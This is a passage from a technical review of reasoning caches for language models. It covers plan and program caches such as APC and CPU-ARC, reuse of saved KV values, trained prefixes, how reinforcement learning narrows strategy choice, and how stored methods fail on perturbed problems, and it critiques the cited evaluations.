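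They also compared APC with a cache that finds similar questions and returns the stored responses. That cache lost a lot of accuracy on hits, but it differed from APC in both its lookup method and what it stored. A cleaner comparison kept keyword lookup and replaced the templates with complete records of earlier work. Accuracy on FinanceBench fell from 85.5 to 72.0 percent and the cost rose slightly, so removing the details from the records helped the small model a great deal.

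Requiring an exact keyword match misses some usable plans. When the system also accepted keywords with a similarity above 80 percent, the hit rate rose from 46 to 54 percent, but accuracy fell from 85.5 to 83.0 percent. Lowering the threshold to 60 percent raised the hit rate to 64 percent and reduced accuracy to 77.0 percent.

Keywords also work less well when requests are short. Basu (2026), in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, tested commands to personal assistants, which are typically three to eight words long, and found that APC's method worked at most 12 percent of the time. Embedding similarity fails on these commands too, because "check email" and "send email" have a similarity of 0.91, while two phrasings of the same command may score only 0.65. Any threshold that accepts the second pair also accepts the first.

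Basu argues that a good cache key needs to be consistent more than accurate. If a system labels every request to check email "calendar", and nothing else gets that label, the cache still works. If the system alternates between two sensible labels, it misses plans it has already stored. Basu instead uses a small classifier trained on eight examples of each kind of request. It was right 91 percent of the time with eight kinds of request, but only 55 percent of the time on a harder set with 20. Basu reimplemented the competing methods, so the results for APC may not match what its developers would get. They designed APC for longer requests, and on GAIA they saw few cache hits on first plans because the tasks were so specific. Most of the savings there came from reusing plans when the agent had to replan partway through a task.

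### Turning one trace into a program

CPU-ARC, the source of the divisor example, goes further than APC by storing complete programs. Belcak and colleagues build these programs from "semantic functions", which are Python functions that each perform one logical step and refer to values and other functions by description. For example, a function may look up "the temperature with unit", and an embedding search finds the stored value with the closest description. A function can call another in the same way, without using its name, so a step written for one problem can in principle be reused in another.

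Semantic functions can also call a small language model for simple jobs, such as picking the number out of "27°C". Each function records in plain English what it does, so a person can read the steps and correct them. If someone fixes a mistake in a stored program, the correction applies to every later use.

A large model, here Claude Opus 4.5, first solves a problem. It then builds a cache entry from its trace in five phases:

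1. It separates the user's question and the final answer from the rest of the text.
2. It breaks the reasoning into steps small enough to be single functions, and marks those that might be useful elsewhere.
3. It decides which parts of the question can vary, replaces them with blanks, and works out which values would keep the reasoning valid.
4. It plans which functions to write, how they depend on one another, and which one runs the whole calculation.
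5. It looks for existing functions to reuse, writes the missing ones and tests them. Other copies of the model judge the results, and Opus rewrites whatever fails. Finally, it tests the complete program, first with the original values and then with values that the small model extracts from the question.

Answering a new question takes four steps:

1. The system compares the question's embedding with those of stored questions and templates. If none is similar enough, the question goes to the large model.
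2. The small model extracts the values that the program needs.
3. The program runs and calls other functions or the small model where necessary.
4. The system returns the answer with a record of the steps.

One entry calculates the pressure of 10 moles of ethane in 4.86 litres at 27°C. The small model extracts the numbers and the temperature unit. One function converts the temperature to 300 kelvins, and the main function applies the ideal gas law, P = nRT/V, to get 5,132 kilopascals. A third function converts the result to other units.

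The printed code for this entry takes the gas model as an input but uses it only in the written record, and it always applies the ideal gas law. For a van der Waals gas, whose molecules attract one another and take up space, the program could therefore return the ideal-gas pressure and label it a van der Waals result.

Another entry comes from a question about the work done by a gas at constant volume, which is zero. If the volume changes, the program returns only a note that the work requires integration. This is safer than returning a wrong answer, but the sample serving code passes a question to the large model only if the cache raises an error or returns "false", so the user would apparently get the note.

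### Reworded and renumbered problems

CPU-ARC assumes that every solvable problem has a program that also solves its variants. This is easy to satisfy if taken literally, because each problem counts as a variant of itself. A program that only prints "9" would satisfy it for the 196 question if 196 were the only number allowed. The assumption is interesting only if the program works for many variants, so tests on changed problems matter more than tests on the originals.

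Belcak and colleagues tested eight sets of problems. The table shows the percentage of original problems that Opus and the cache solved, and the percentage of changed problems that the cache passed. MMLU-Pro contains exam questions from many subjects, and SciBench contains problems from university science textbooks.

| Problem set | Opus | Cache | New wording | New values | Both new | Times cheaper than Opus |
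|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 94.5 | 91.6 | 89 |
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 99.3 | 95.1 | 262 |
| AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 93.3 | 98.4 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 291 |
| AIME 2026 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 97.9 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 281 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 83.8 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 38 |
| GSM8K | 98.5 | 98.0 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 16 |
| MMLU-Pro | 88.0 | 89.0 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 91.9 | 23 |
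| SciBench | 85.2 | 88.2 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 83 |

When both the wording and the values changed, the cache was right 91 to 96 percent of the time. This is good evidence that a model can extract a working program from a single trace, even on hard problems. A program that just returned the original answer would have failed nearly all the tests with new values.

Accuracy on the original problems is much less informative, because the last phase of building an entry compares the program's answer with the benchmark's correct answer. If they differ, Opus gets feedback and tries again. On AIME 2025, the cache solved 28 of 30 problems, while Opus had solved 25. Belcak and colleagues attribute the gain to slips Opus sometimes makes near the end of correct reasoning, which the program avoids. They may be right, but checking against the correct answer would also raise the score. Building the entries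 without the correct answers would show how much of the gain remains. A system in ordinary use would have to build them this way, since it rarely knows the right answer in advance.

The tests with changed problems are also limited, because the researchers made variants only of problems that the cache had already solved. On GPQA-Diamond, the cache solved 83.8 percent of the originals and 94.0 percent of the variants with both changes. If it had also failed on variants of the unsolved problems, its overall success rate would have been about 79 percent. The comparable figure for Opus is unknown, because the table doesn't show how well Opus solves the variants from scratch.

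Opus 4.5 also carried out almost every step of the experiment. It solved the original problems, wrote the programs, invented the variants, worked out the answers to variants with new values, and judged the results. The researchers accepted a variant only if two copies of Opus agreed, which probably excluded problems on which Opus is inconsistent. Opus also chose which values to change by breaking its earlier reasoning into steps, much as it had done when writing the program, so the tests may mostly change things the program already allows for. A person writing a new problem might change something else, such as the gas model.

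### Where the lower cost comes from

Asking Opus cost 16 to 291 times as much as using the cache, but building a cache entry cost 12 to 84 times as much as solving the problem once. Belcak and colleagues attribute the low cost of using the cache to running the method on an ordinary processor, with little use of language models. Their token counts suggest a different explanation for some of the problem sets.

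| Problem set | Tokens Opus writes | Tokens the small model reads | Tokens the small model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4,374 | 8,496 | 1,156 |
| MATH-500 | 1,529 | 7,549 | 1,358 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 2,779 | 24,700 | 6,648 |
| GSM8K | 386 | 10,949 | 1,915 |

The small model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, generates almost as much text as Opus on MATH-500 and far more on GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K. At Opus's prices, its work on an average MATH-500 problem would cost about 7 cents, compared with 4 cents for solving the problem from scratch. The cache is cheaper because the small model costs less than a hundredth as much as Opus per output token. Savings are largest on AIME because the program also replaces most of the generated text there.

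The results thus depend on whether such a small model can do the language work. The researchers trained it for this job on a synthetic dataset expanded from about 20 percent of the requests logged during their own benchmark runs, so its training questions were much like those in the tests. They say that small commercial models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 always managed the same work without this training, but those models cost more, so a new application might save less at first.

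### Programs for problems that people write separately

All of these tests start with a problem that has its own entry in the cache, so the results show reuse among variants of a problem but not whether a program can solve an independently written one. Belcak and colleagues put the entries into one shared cache, so they could have counted how many of the 500 MATH problems an entry from another problem could solve. They also don't measure how often the cache wrongly accepts a question for which it has no suitable program. They expect a cache to grow more slowly than the number of problems it covers, but give no figures.

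Older systems provide some discouraging evidence. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems that build libraries while solving mathematics problems. TroVE stores Python functions, and LEGO-Prover stores lemmas, which are small proved statements that can help prove larger ones. On 3,201 questions from MATH, the dataset behind MATH-500, TroVE stored 15 functions. It reused them successfully three times, once to check for a perfect square and twice to check for a prime. LEGO-Prover produced over 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 appeared in the prompts for its successful proofs. Only one of these appeared word for word in two solutions.

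Both systems were reported to be more accurate than simpler methods, but reuse doesn't seem to be the reason. When the researchers stopped TroVE from reusing functions and kept the number of attempts the same, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) likewise attributes TroVE's advantage to extra computation.

Counting exact copies could miss useful reuse, since a model might adapt an old lemma to a new proof. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si looked for such adaptation in LEGO-Prover with newer models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. The models did adapt lemmas from their prompts, but a lemma that helped with one problem was no more likely to appear in a second solution than a lemma the models hadn't been shown. Each LEGO-Prover attempt also cost 6 to 14 times as much as an attempt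 with a simpler method, which did about as well or better on the same budget.

These systems and models are weaker than CPU-ARC and Opus 4.5, and searching by description might find functions that they missed. But Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that MATH itself is part of the problem. Its questions differ widely, and standard programming libraries already contain many of the steps they share. For example, the Python library SymPy has a function that counts divisors, so a model that can call it gains little from storing its own version.

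Programs look more promising when people send nearly the same request many times with different details. In FinanceBench, the first 20 percent of the requests produced 15 plans and the last 20 percent only four, because later requests increasingly matched existing keywords. Chakraborty and colleagues designed GenCache for this kind of work. It waits until it has collected several requests with the same structure, then asks a language model to infer a program from the requests and their responses. By then there is evidence that the request repeats, and the examples show which parts vary. GenCache tests the program before storing it with a pattern that describes which requests it can handle. If the program later raises an error or its output fails a basic check, the request goes to the language model, but a wrong answer in the right format can pass the check.

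## Storing strategies inside the model

Strategies stored as written advice or programs stay outside the model, which has to read or call them. A system can also store earlier work as numbers the model uses directly, either saved internal values or changes to the weights it learned in training.

### Why saved values depend on earlier text

The keys and values in a KV cache are lists of numbers, one of each for every token in every layer of the model. When the model processes a new token, each layer computes a third list, the query. It compares the query with the keys of all tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values:

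output = Σ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the new token's query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, d is the length of the lists, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1.

The next layer computes keys and values from this output, so above the first layer, a token's keys and values depend on the earlier text as well as on the token itself. Suppose a model has written "add one to each" while counting the divisors of 196. The saved values for "each" may carry information about the exponents in the prime factorization of 196, which are 2 and 2. If those values were reused on a question about 144, whose exponents are 4 and 2, they could mislead the model, although the words would still be good advice.

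Many models also rotate the numbers in each key by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. To move a key from position 500 to position 20, a program can undo the first rotation and apply the second. This corrects the position exactly, but the old text still influences the key.

### Reusing values from earlier tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Augmented Generation*, treat that influence as an advantage. If the values for a few tokens carry information about a whole trace, a system can save those few and drop the rest. They presented *Log-Augmented Generation* at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The method works like this:

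1. An agent built on Llama-3.1-8B works on a question in rounds. In each round, it either answers or writes a follow-up query.
2. The program runs all of the agent's responses to that question through the model together, but saves the keys and values of only the last response.
3. When the agent works on a new question, the program compares its current query with the text of the saved responses and picks the three with the closest embeddings.
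4. The program corrects the positions of the saved values and places them before the prompt.

The researchers filled the store with 70 percent of each dataset, including questions the agent had got wrong, and tested on the rest. 2WikiMultiHop, like MuSiQue, contains questions that combine several facts. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers. For the fourth column, the program computed the saved values from only the last response.

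| Dataset | No store | Last response as text | Values without earlier context | Values with earlier context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.0 | 30.7 | 28.7 | 32.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHop | 51.6 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 55.2 |
| GPQA | 18.5 | 18.5 | 19.3 | 30.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.3 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 42.3 |

The earlier context clearly helps, but outside GPQA, saved values beat the plain text of the same responses by only 0.2 to 1.5 points. The GPQA result is hard to interpret. Guessing would score 25 percent because the questions have four options, yet the agent without a store scored lower, presumably because it often gave no answer. The test set also had only about 135 questions.

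The store also reduced the number of rounds by 13 to 31 percent. The number of rounds is a rough measure of computation, since rounds can differ in length and the model has to attend to the inserted values in each one.

When Chen and colleagues allowed 20 or more rounds, the store corrected 309 answers across the four datasets, but it also introduced errors in 226 of the 1,001 answers that the agent had got right without it. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 47 answers and introduced 45 errors.

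Much of the benefit on the fact-based questions probably comes from stored facts. In one example, the question is which character the producer of the film *Mistress* played in *The Godfather Part II*. The store supplies a trace from a different question, and that trace mentions that Robert De Niro played Vito Corleone. The agent then answers "Vito Corleone" in one round, after previously taking nine rounds and getting the answer wrong. But its new trace names Barry Primus as the producer, so the correct answer doesn't follow from its reasoning. An example from GPQA looks more like reuse of a method, because earlier work on counting a molecule's possible spatial forms helps the agent notice a kind of variation it had overlooked.

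Saved values take far more space than text. The stores ranged from 27 to 46 gigabytes, or roughly 16 to 86 megabytes per question. Saving only the final answer or query in each response cut this to 5 to 7.3 gigabytes but slightly lowered accuracy on three of the datasets. Saving more didn't reliably improve accuracy, which fell from 42.3 to 34.3 percent on MMLU-Pro when the last three responses were saved instead of one. The values also work only in the model that computed them, so an operator who switches models has to rebuild the store, whereas written templates can be reused in another model.

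### Training a set of values

Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonCACHE*, don't save the values of any particular text. They add a fixed number of artificial keys and values, called a prefix, to the start of the KV cache in every layer. Then they adjust these numbers until the model predicts a large set of worked solutions as well as possible, which means minimising

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, P)

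where xₜ is the next token of a solution and P is the prefix. The model's own weights stay the same. Worked examples in a prompt also produce keys and values at the start of the cache, but only ones that the model can compute from text. Training can reach others, and a short prefix can draw on far more examples than would fit in a prompt.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a prefix for Llama 2 scored 44.8 percentage points higher than the best selection of worked examples in the prompt and used 90 percent less computation to answer. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and adding more examples to its prompt eventually lowered its performance. A current model might make better use of the examples.

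Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training and changes its weights, is a stronger competitor. Gupta and colleagues compared the prefix with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a version that uses less compute and adds a small correction to the weights. The prefix needed 59 percent less training data than LoRA to reach 50 percent on GSM8K. On GPQA-Diamond, a prefix for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 41.9 percent, 11 percent better than full fine-tuning, with responses 34 percent shorter. If the 11 percent is a relative gain, the prefix answered about eight more of the 198 questions correctly.

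None of the methods improved on the original model's 13 percent on AIME. The researchers had limited both the training traces and the model's reasoning to 4,096 tokens, which is short for competition mathematics.

They suggest that the prefix shortens reasoning because it makes a procedure available immediately, whereas a fine-tuned model has to write the procedure out before using it. Their results count against this explanation. LoRA also stores what it learns in the weights, but it produced the shortest responses, with lower accuracy.

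They also prove a theorem about how many new directions each method can add to a layer's output. The output is an average of values, so it can only combine directions already present among them. If the input contains t independent directions, a LoRA correction of rank r (the number of independent directions it can act on) adds at most the smaller of t and r. A prefix with m values can add up to m, if the layer has room for them. The theorem covers one layer and a fixed input, and doesn't show that the extra directions help with reasoning.

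ReasonCACHE applies the same prefix to every question, so it can't retrieve the wrong entry, but it also can't choose a method for a particular question. Adding a strategy requires training again. In these respects, the prefix is more like fine-tuning than a reasoning cache.

### Fine-tuning on traces that use behaviours

Didolkar and colleagues tried to move their handbook of written behaviours into models' weights. R1-Llama-70B solved each problem in a training set, extracted behaviours from its trace, and solved the problem again with those behaviours in the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned four other models on the problems and the second set of traces, leaving the behaviours out of the input. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies of the same models on the first set of traces. They tested all the models without behaviours in the prompt.

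On AIME 2024 and 2025, models trained on behaviour-based traces were more accurate than those given ordinary fine-tuning at nearly every token limit from 2,048 to 8,192, and they generated fewer tokens. The difference was especially clear for Qwen2.5-14B, which started without reasoning training. Its accuracy rose sharply with the token limit after training on the behaviour-based traces, but only modestly after ordinary fine-tuning.

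More accurate training data can't explain much of this, because the final answer was correct in 44.4 percent of the behaviour-based traces and 42.7 percent of the ordinary ones.

Another possible explanation is that the new traces were more direct because the behaviours came from an earlier attempt at the same problem, which gave the model some knowledge of what had worked. Any notes from that attempt might have had the same effect. Training on second attempts written with ordinary summaries would test this. As in the handbook tests, the token limits also favour a model that writes less.

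A model trained this way doesn't have to look up strategies, but a faulty behaviour is harder to correct. Removing a bad rule about divisors from the weights requires more training, whereas an operator can delete it from a handbook.

### Reinforcement learning as a choice of strategy

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this training changes the strategies a model uses.

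Researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, then ran the original and trained models 16 times on each of 240 questions from six benchmarks. A language model described the main method in each response and grouped responses that used the same one. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 0.38 to 0.78). On one programming question, the original model used three methods across its 16 responses, while the trained model used only one.

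Training made the strategy easier to predict for a given question. But the grouping was separate for each question, so the counts don't show whether the model used the same strategy for different questions.

In 12.7 percent of its responses, the trained model used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. These methods weren't necessarily new, because a method that the original model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of being absent from 16 attempts.

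The researchers then built a mathematical model in which all questions share a finite library of strategies. For a question x, the language model first picks a strategy z and then produces an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) π(y | x, z)

An attempt succeeds only if its strategy is valid for the question and its answer is correct. Training can change both which strategy the model chooses and how it carries that strategy out. Training also includes a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

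The main result describes how training on some questions affects the choice on a new question, x′:

πₜ(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × Πᵢ [πₜ(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

Here π₀ is the original model, πₜ is the model after training for time t, and c(x′, xᵢ) measures how much the model's internal description of the new question overlaps with that of training question xᵢ. If training doubles a strategy's probability on a training question whose overlap with the new question is 1, the strategy's weight on the new question also doubles, before the probabilities are scaled to add to 1.

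Suppose a model is trained on a single question, which asks for the number of divisors of 720,720. Before training, it uses the rule about exponents half the time and lists pairs of divisors the other half. There are 120 pairs, so it only succeeds with the rule, and training raises the rule's share to 90 percent. The trained model is then asked which two whole numbers multiply to 196 and add up to 53. Listing pairs finds 4 and 49, but the rule can't find them because it only counts divisors. If the original model would also split evenly between the two methods on this question, and the overlap is 0.5, training shifts the odds in favour of the rule to √(0.9/0.1), or 3 to 1. The chance that the model lists pairs, and so can find the answer, falls from 50 to 25 percent.

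With enough training and a vanishingly small penalty, the model keeps only the strategies with the most support from the training questions, weighted by overlap. The chance of success goes to zero if none of these strategies is valid for the new question, while the model always picks a suitable one if they are all valid. Training can therefore improve or worsen performance on new questions without adding anything to the library.

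These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the model's internal descriptions of questions stay fixed during training, that the descriptions of different training questions don't overlap (the researchers say a weaker condition is enough), and that the model can learn the right answers to all training questions. Predicting success on a new question also requires assuming that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on that question. In practice, training changes the descriptions, and reasoning traces often switch strategy halfway.

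The experiments showed transfer in both directions. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems and includes a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
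| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

The theory allows for all of these changes, but the scores don't test it, because we can't tell from them what the overlaps are or which strategies are valid. Some changes may have little to do with strategy. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have taught Qwen so much about reading passages, and it may just have learned to give answers in the expected form. After fine-tuning on written solutions, both models scored zero on HaluEval, a test with yes-or-no answers. Guessing would score higher, so they probably failed to answer in the required format.

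Cheng and colleagues also measured how many problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A method that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. If training makes those successes ten times rarer, the chance falls to about 10 percent. On AIME 2024, Qwen's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.7 to 33.5 percent, while the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts fell from 90 to 83.3 percent, a loss of only two problems out of 30. On a planning task called BoxNet, single-attempt accuracy rose too, and the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34 to 51 percent. A cache might help keep rare methods available after training has made a model less likely to try them.

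### Why training may favour repetitive reasoning

The library model offers one reason trained reasoning repeats. Reinforcement learning can only reward strategies tried by the model, which tries common ones more often. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, Cheng and colleagues' model ends up using only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. A valid method can therefore dominate because it was already common, even if a rarer one takes fewer steps.

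A second reason may be that some kinds of reasoning are easier to learn. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find the shortest path through graphs with up to seven layers of points, where each link had a length. They generated the training traces by program, so they could change the order of the steps while keeping every trace correct.

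In an example network, A leads to B and C, both of these lead to D, and D leads to E. The route from A to D has length 6 through B and 2 through C, and the link from D to E has length 2. An efficient trace works layer by layer. It finds the distances to B and C, compares the two routes to D, and extends the shorter one to E, taking five steps in all. A depth-first trace follows A–B–D–E to the end, returns to A, finds the shorter route to D, and recalculates the distance to E. This takes six steps, but most of them just continue the path from the step before.

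In the training data, layer-by-layer traces averaged 33 steps, depth-first traces 58, and traces that explored paths in random order 43. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the depth-first models trained on about a third fewer networks than the layer-by-layer models. On new networks, the depth-first models still found the path with the lowest total weight most often, followed by the layer-by-layer models and then the random-order models.

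Accuracy was related to how confidently the models predicted the next token. Confidence was highest for depth-first traces, where the next step usually builds on the last, and low for the random order. Extra length alone doesn't explain the advantage of depth-first traces. When the researchers repeated every step of the layer-by-layer traces, accuracy fell slightly, although the resulting traces were longer than the depth-first ones.

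Less predictable training traces could also make a model repeat itself. In one version, the program randomly discarded completed steps, so the trace had to redo them later. The training traces averaged 65 steps, but when the model always chose the most likely next token, it averaged 231 steps and often got stuck in loops. It found the optimal path 18 percent of the time. When it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, it averaged 74 steps and succeeded 81 percent of the time.

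Alberghi and colleagues trained models with 28.5 million parameters on a single kind of problem in an artificial language. They compared only a few kinds of trace, so confidence may accompany better learning without causing it. The traces were already finished, so the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning leads to the same preference. But if large models learn in a similar way, they may learn routines in which each step is easy to predict from the last, even when those routines are longer than necessary.

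A model's most regular strategy may therefore be a poor one to copy into a reasoning cache. The models learned the depth-first routine more easily, but it took about 75 percent more steps than the layer-by-layer method. An ordinary program can run the layer-by-layer method without difficulty, so a cache that stores programs could use it even if the model itself would reason more reliably with the depth-first routine.

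## When a stored strategy does not fit

A strategy that was correct for one problem gives a wrong answer if the new problem calls for a different one. Caches usually find strategies by comparing the wording of questions, but changing one word can make the stored method fail. This can happen whether the cache stores advice, programs or the model's internal values.

### Similar wording and the same method

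Suppose a cache holds one strategy, stored under the question "How many divisors does 196 have?" The strategy is to factorise the number into primes, add one to each exponent and multiply the results. A new question can resemble the stored one in its wording, in the method needed to solve it, in both or in neither.

| | Same method | Different method |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | How many divisors does 144 have? | How many even divisors does 196 have? |
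| Different wording | In how many ways can 196 chairs stand in equal rows? | What is the sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …? |

A lookup that compares wording should handle the question about 144 and the infinite series, because the wording is a good guide to the method there. It will probably miss the question about chairs, even though the answer is again the number of divisors of 196. It will probably also return the stored strategy for the question about even divisors, which is a false hit because the strategy does not fit.

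The stored method gives 9, as before, but 196 has only 6 even divisors: 2, 4, 14, 28, 98 and 196. Since 196 = 2² × 7² and an even divisor must contain at least one 2, the exponent of 2 can be 1 or 2 and the exponent of 7 can be 0, 1 or 2, which gives 2 × 3 = 6. The stored method also counts the odd divisors 1, 7 and 49.

A capable model that treats the strategy as advice might make this correction, but a stored program that takes only the number 196 as input would return 9.

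To see what a similarity threshold can do, suppose the new questions' embeddings have these invented similarities to the stored one: 0.97 for the divisors of 144, 0.95 for the even divisors of 196, and 0.60 for the chairs.

| Threshold | Divisors of 144 | Even divisors of 196 | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | hit | false hit | hit |
| 0.90 | hit | false hit | miss |
| 0.96 | hit | correctly rejected | miss |
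| 0.99 | miss | correctly rejected | miss |

No threshold gets all three right, because the chairs become a miss before the false hit disappears.

The best threshold depends on how much a false hit costs. Let *p* be the probability that the returned strategy fits, *S* the saving if it does and *L* the loss if it doesn't. Using the strategy pays on average when *pS* is larger than (1 − *p*)*L*, or

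p > L / (S + L)

If the harm from a wrong answer is 19 times the benefit of a hit, reusing a stored strategy is worthwhile only when the probability that it fits is above 95 percent. A similarity score of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95 percent chance of fitting, so an operator would have to estimate that chance from the share of past lookups with similar scores that returned a strategy that fit.

### Small changes that break a method

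*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that separates changes in wording from changes in method. Twelve doctoral students took 279 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset and wrote a simple variant of each, which the original method still solves, and a hard variant, which it doesn't. They changed as little of the text as possible. Both variants have different answers from the original problem, so a model can't succeed by remembering that problem's answer. The CPU-ARC tests used only simple variants, so they couldn't show what happens when the method stops working.

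In one original problem, the task is to find the probability that three people picked at random from ten at a round table are sitting side by side. Ten of the 120 possible groups of three sit side by side, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three people speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit side by side, but the second speaker must also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. In the response that Huang and colleagues print, Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied only the condition that the three sit side by side and answered 1/12. It got the problem right in 10 of 20 attempts.

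An embedding search barely distinguishes the two kinds of variant. Huang and colleagues used each variant to search for its original among all 279 and scored the result as one divided by the original's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. The average was 0.995 for the simple variants and 0.986 for the hard ones, which means the original came first in at least 97 percent of searches with hard variants. A cache that returned the closest entry would therefore nearly always return the original solution for a hard variant, even though the method in that solution doesn't fit. The score depends only on rank, so a similarity threshold might still reject some of these matches.

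The researchers tested 18 models, first without help and then with the original problem and its solution in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them. The first three are reasoning models.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Simple variant, solution shown | Hard variant | Hard variant, solution shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
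| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 94.6 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 72.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |

Every model did much worse on the hard variants. That alone doesn't prove that the models applied the old method, because the students who wrote the variants also had to make them require more advanced mathematics. Huang and colleagues found better evidence by inspecting 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude's to a familiar technique or assumption that no longer applied. If 40 percent holds for all 56 problems on which o1-mini solved an easier version but failed the hard one, it made this mistake on about 22 of the 279 problems, or 8 percent. With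 a sample of only 20, though, the true share of o1-mini's errors could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent.

Sometimes a model carried over only the form of the original answer. One original problem is to find all whole numbers that satisfy an equation. Its hard variant changes the equation and requires only the smallest solution. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both 10 and 13 as the answer instead of just 10.

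Showing Claude 3.5 Sonnet the original solution raised its accuracy by 25 points on the simple variants, where the method works, and by 11 points on the hard variants. On the hard variants, 57 of Claude's answers became correct and 27 became wrong, while for o1-mini 24 became correct and 24 became wrong. Huang and colleagues attribute the new errors to the solution misleading the models. Some of these errors are probably due to chance, because the models often give different answers when they retry a problem. There was no second run without the solution to show how many errors would have appeared anyway.

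On average, a solution with the wrong method did little harm and often helped. It helped more than a random solved problem from the same branch of mathematics, which gave Claude a score of 40.9 percent on the hard variants. The original solution still contained relevant facts and partial steps, and the models, unlike a stored program, could ignore the rest.

These tests did not allow the models to run code, because a program that tries every possibility would have solved many of the problems easily. Such programs may also be safer to store than shortcuts. A program that counts divisors by testing every number up to 196 needs just one more condition to count only the even ones, whereas the rule about exponents needs a new argument. Either change still requires the system to detect the word "even" in the question.

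All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier, and models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current models. In tests, agents using models from 2026 make related mistakes, though on very different tasks.

### Worked examples that lower accuracy

Reasoning models sometimes do worse with a correct example than with none. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five small and medium-sized reasoning models worked examples from a collection of 114,000 problems with long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, they used the examples whose questions had the closest embeddings. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percent, and three examples lowered it by up to 35 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, the losses were 1 to 5 percent with one example and 4 to 8 percent with three.

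These results look worse than those of Huang and colleagues, whose reasoning models did no worse on average when shown the original solution. This may be because Huang and colleagues used short solutions to problems that differed from the test question by a few words, while DeepSeek-R1's traces are long and came from whatever similar problem the collection contained. Wang and colleagues didn't test irrelevant text of the same length, so part of the loss may come from the length of the prompt and not from the strategies in it.

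A model can make two kinds of mistake when a stored strategy does not fit. In the first, it copies steps from the example because the two questions share some words. One example asks for two four-digit numbers, formed from the digits 1 to 8, that are as close together as possible. Its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question uses the same digits but asks about numbers divisible by 22. The model reused the split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18.

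This case is less clear than Wang and colleagues suggest, because the copied conclusion can be correct. If a number uses each digit from 1 to 8 once, its digits add up to 36. For the number to be divisible by 11, the sum of the digits in odd positions and the sum of those in even positions must differ by a multiple of 11. Each sum is between 10 and 26, so they differ by at most 16. They can't differ by 11, because their total would then be odd, so they must be equal. The copied step is still incomplete, because divisibility by 22 also requires an even last digit.

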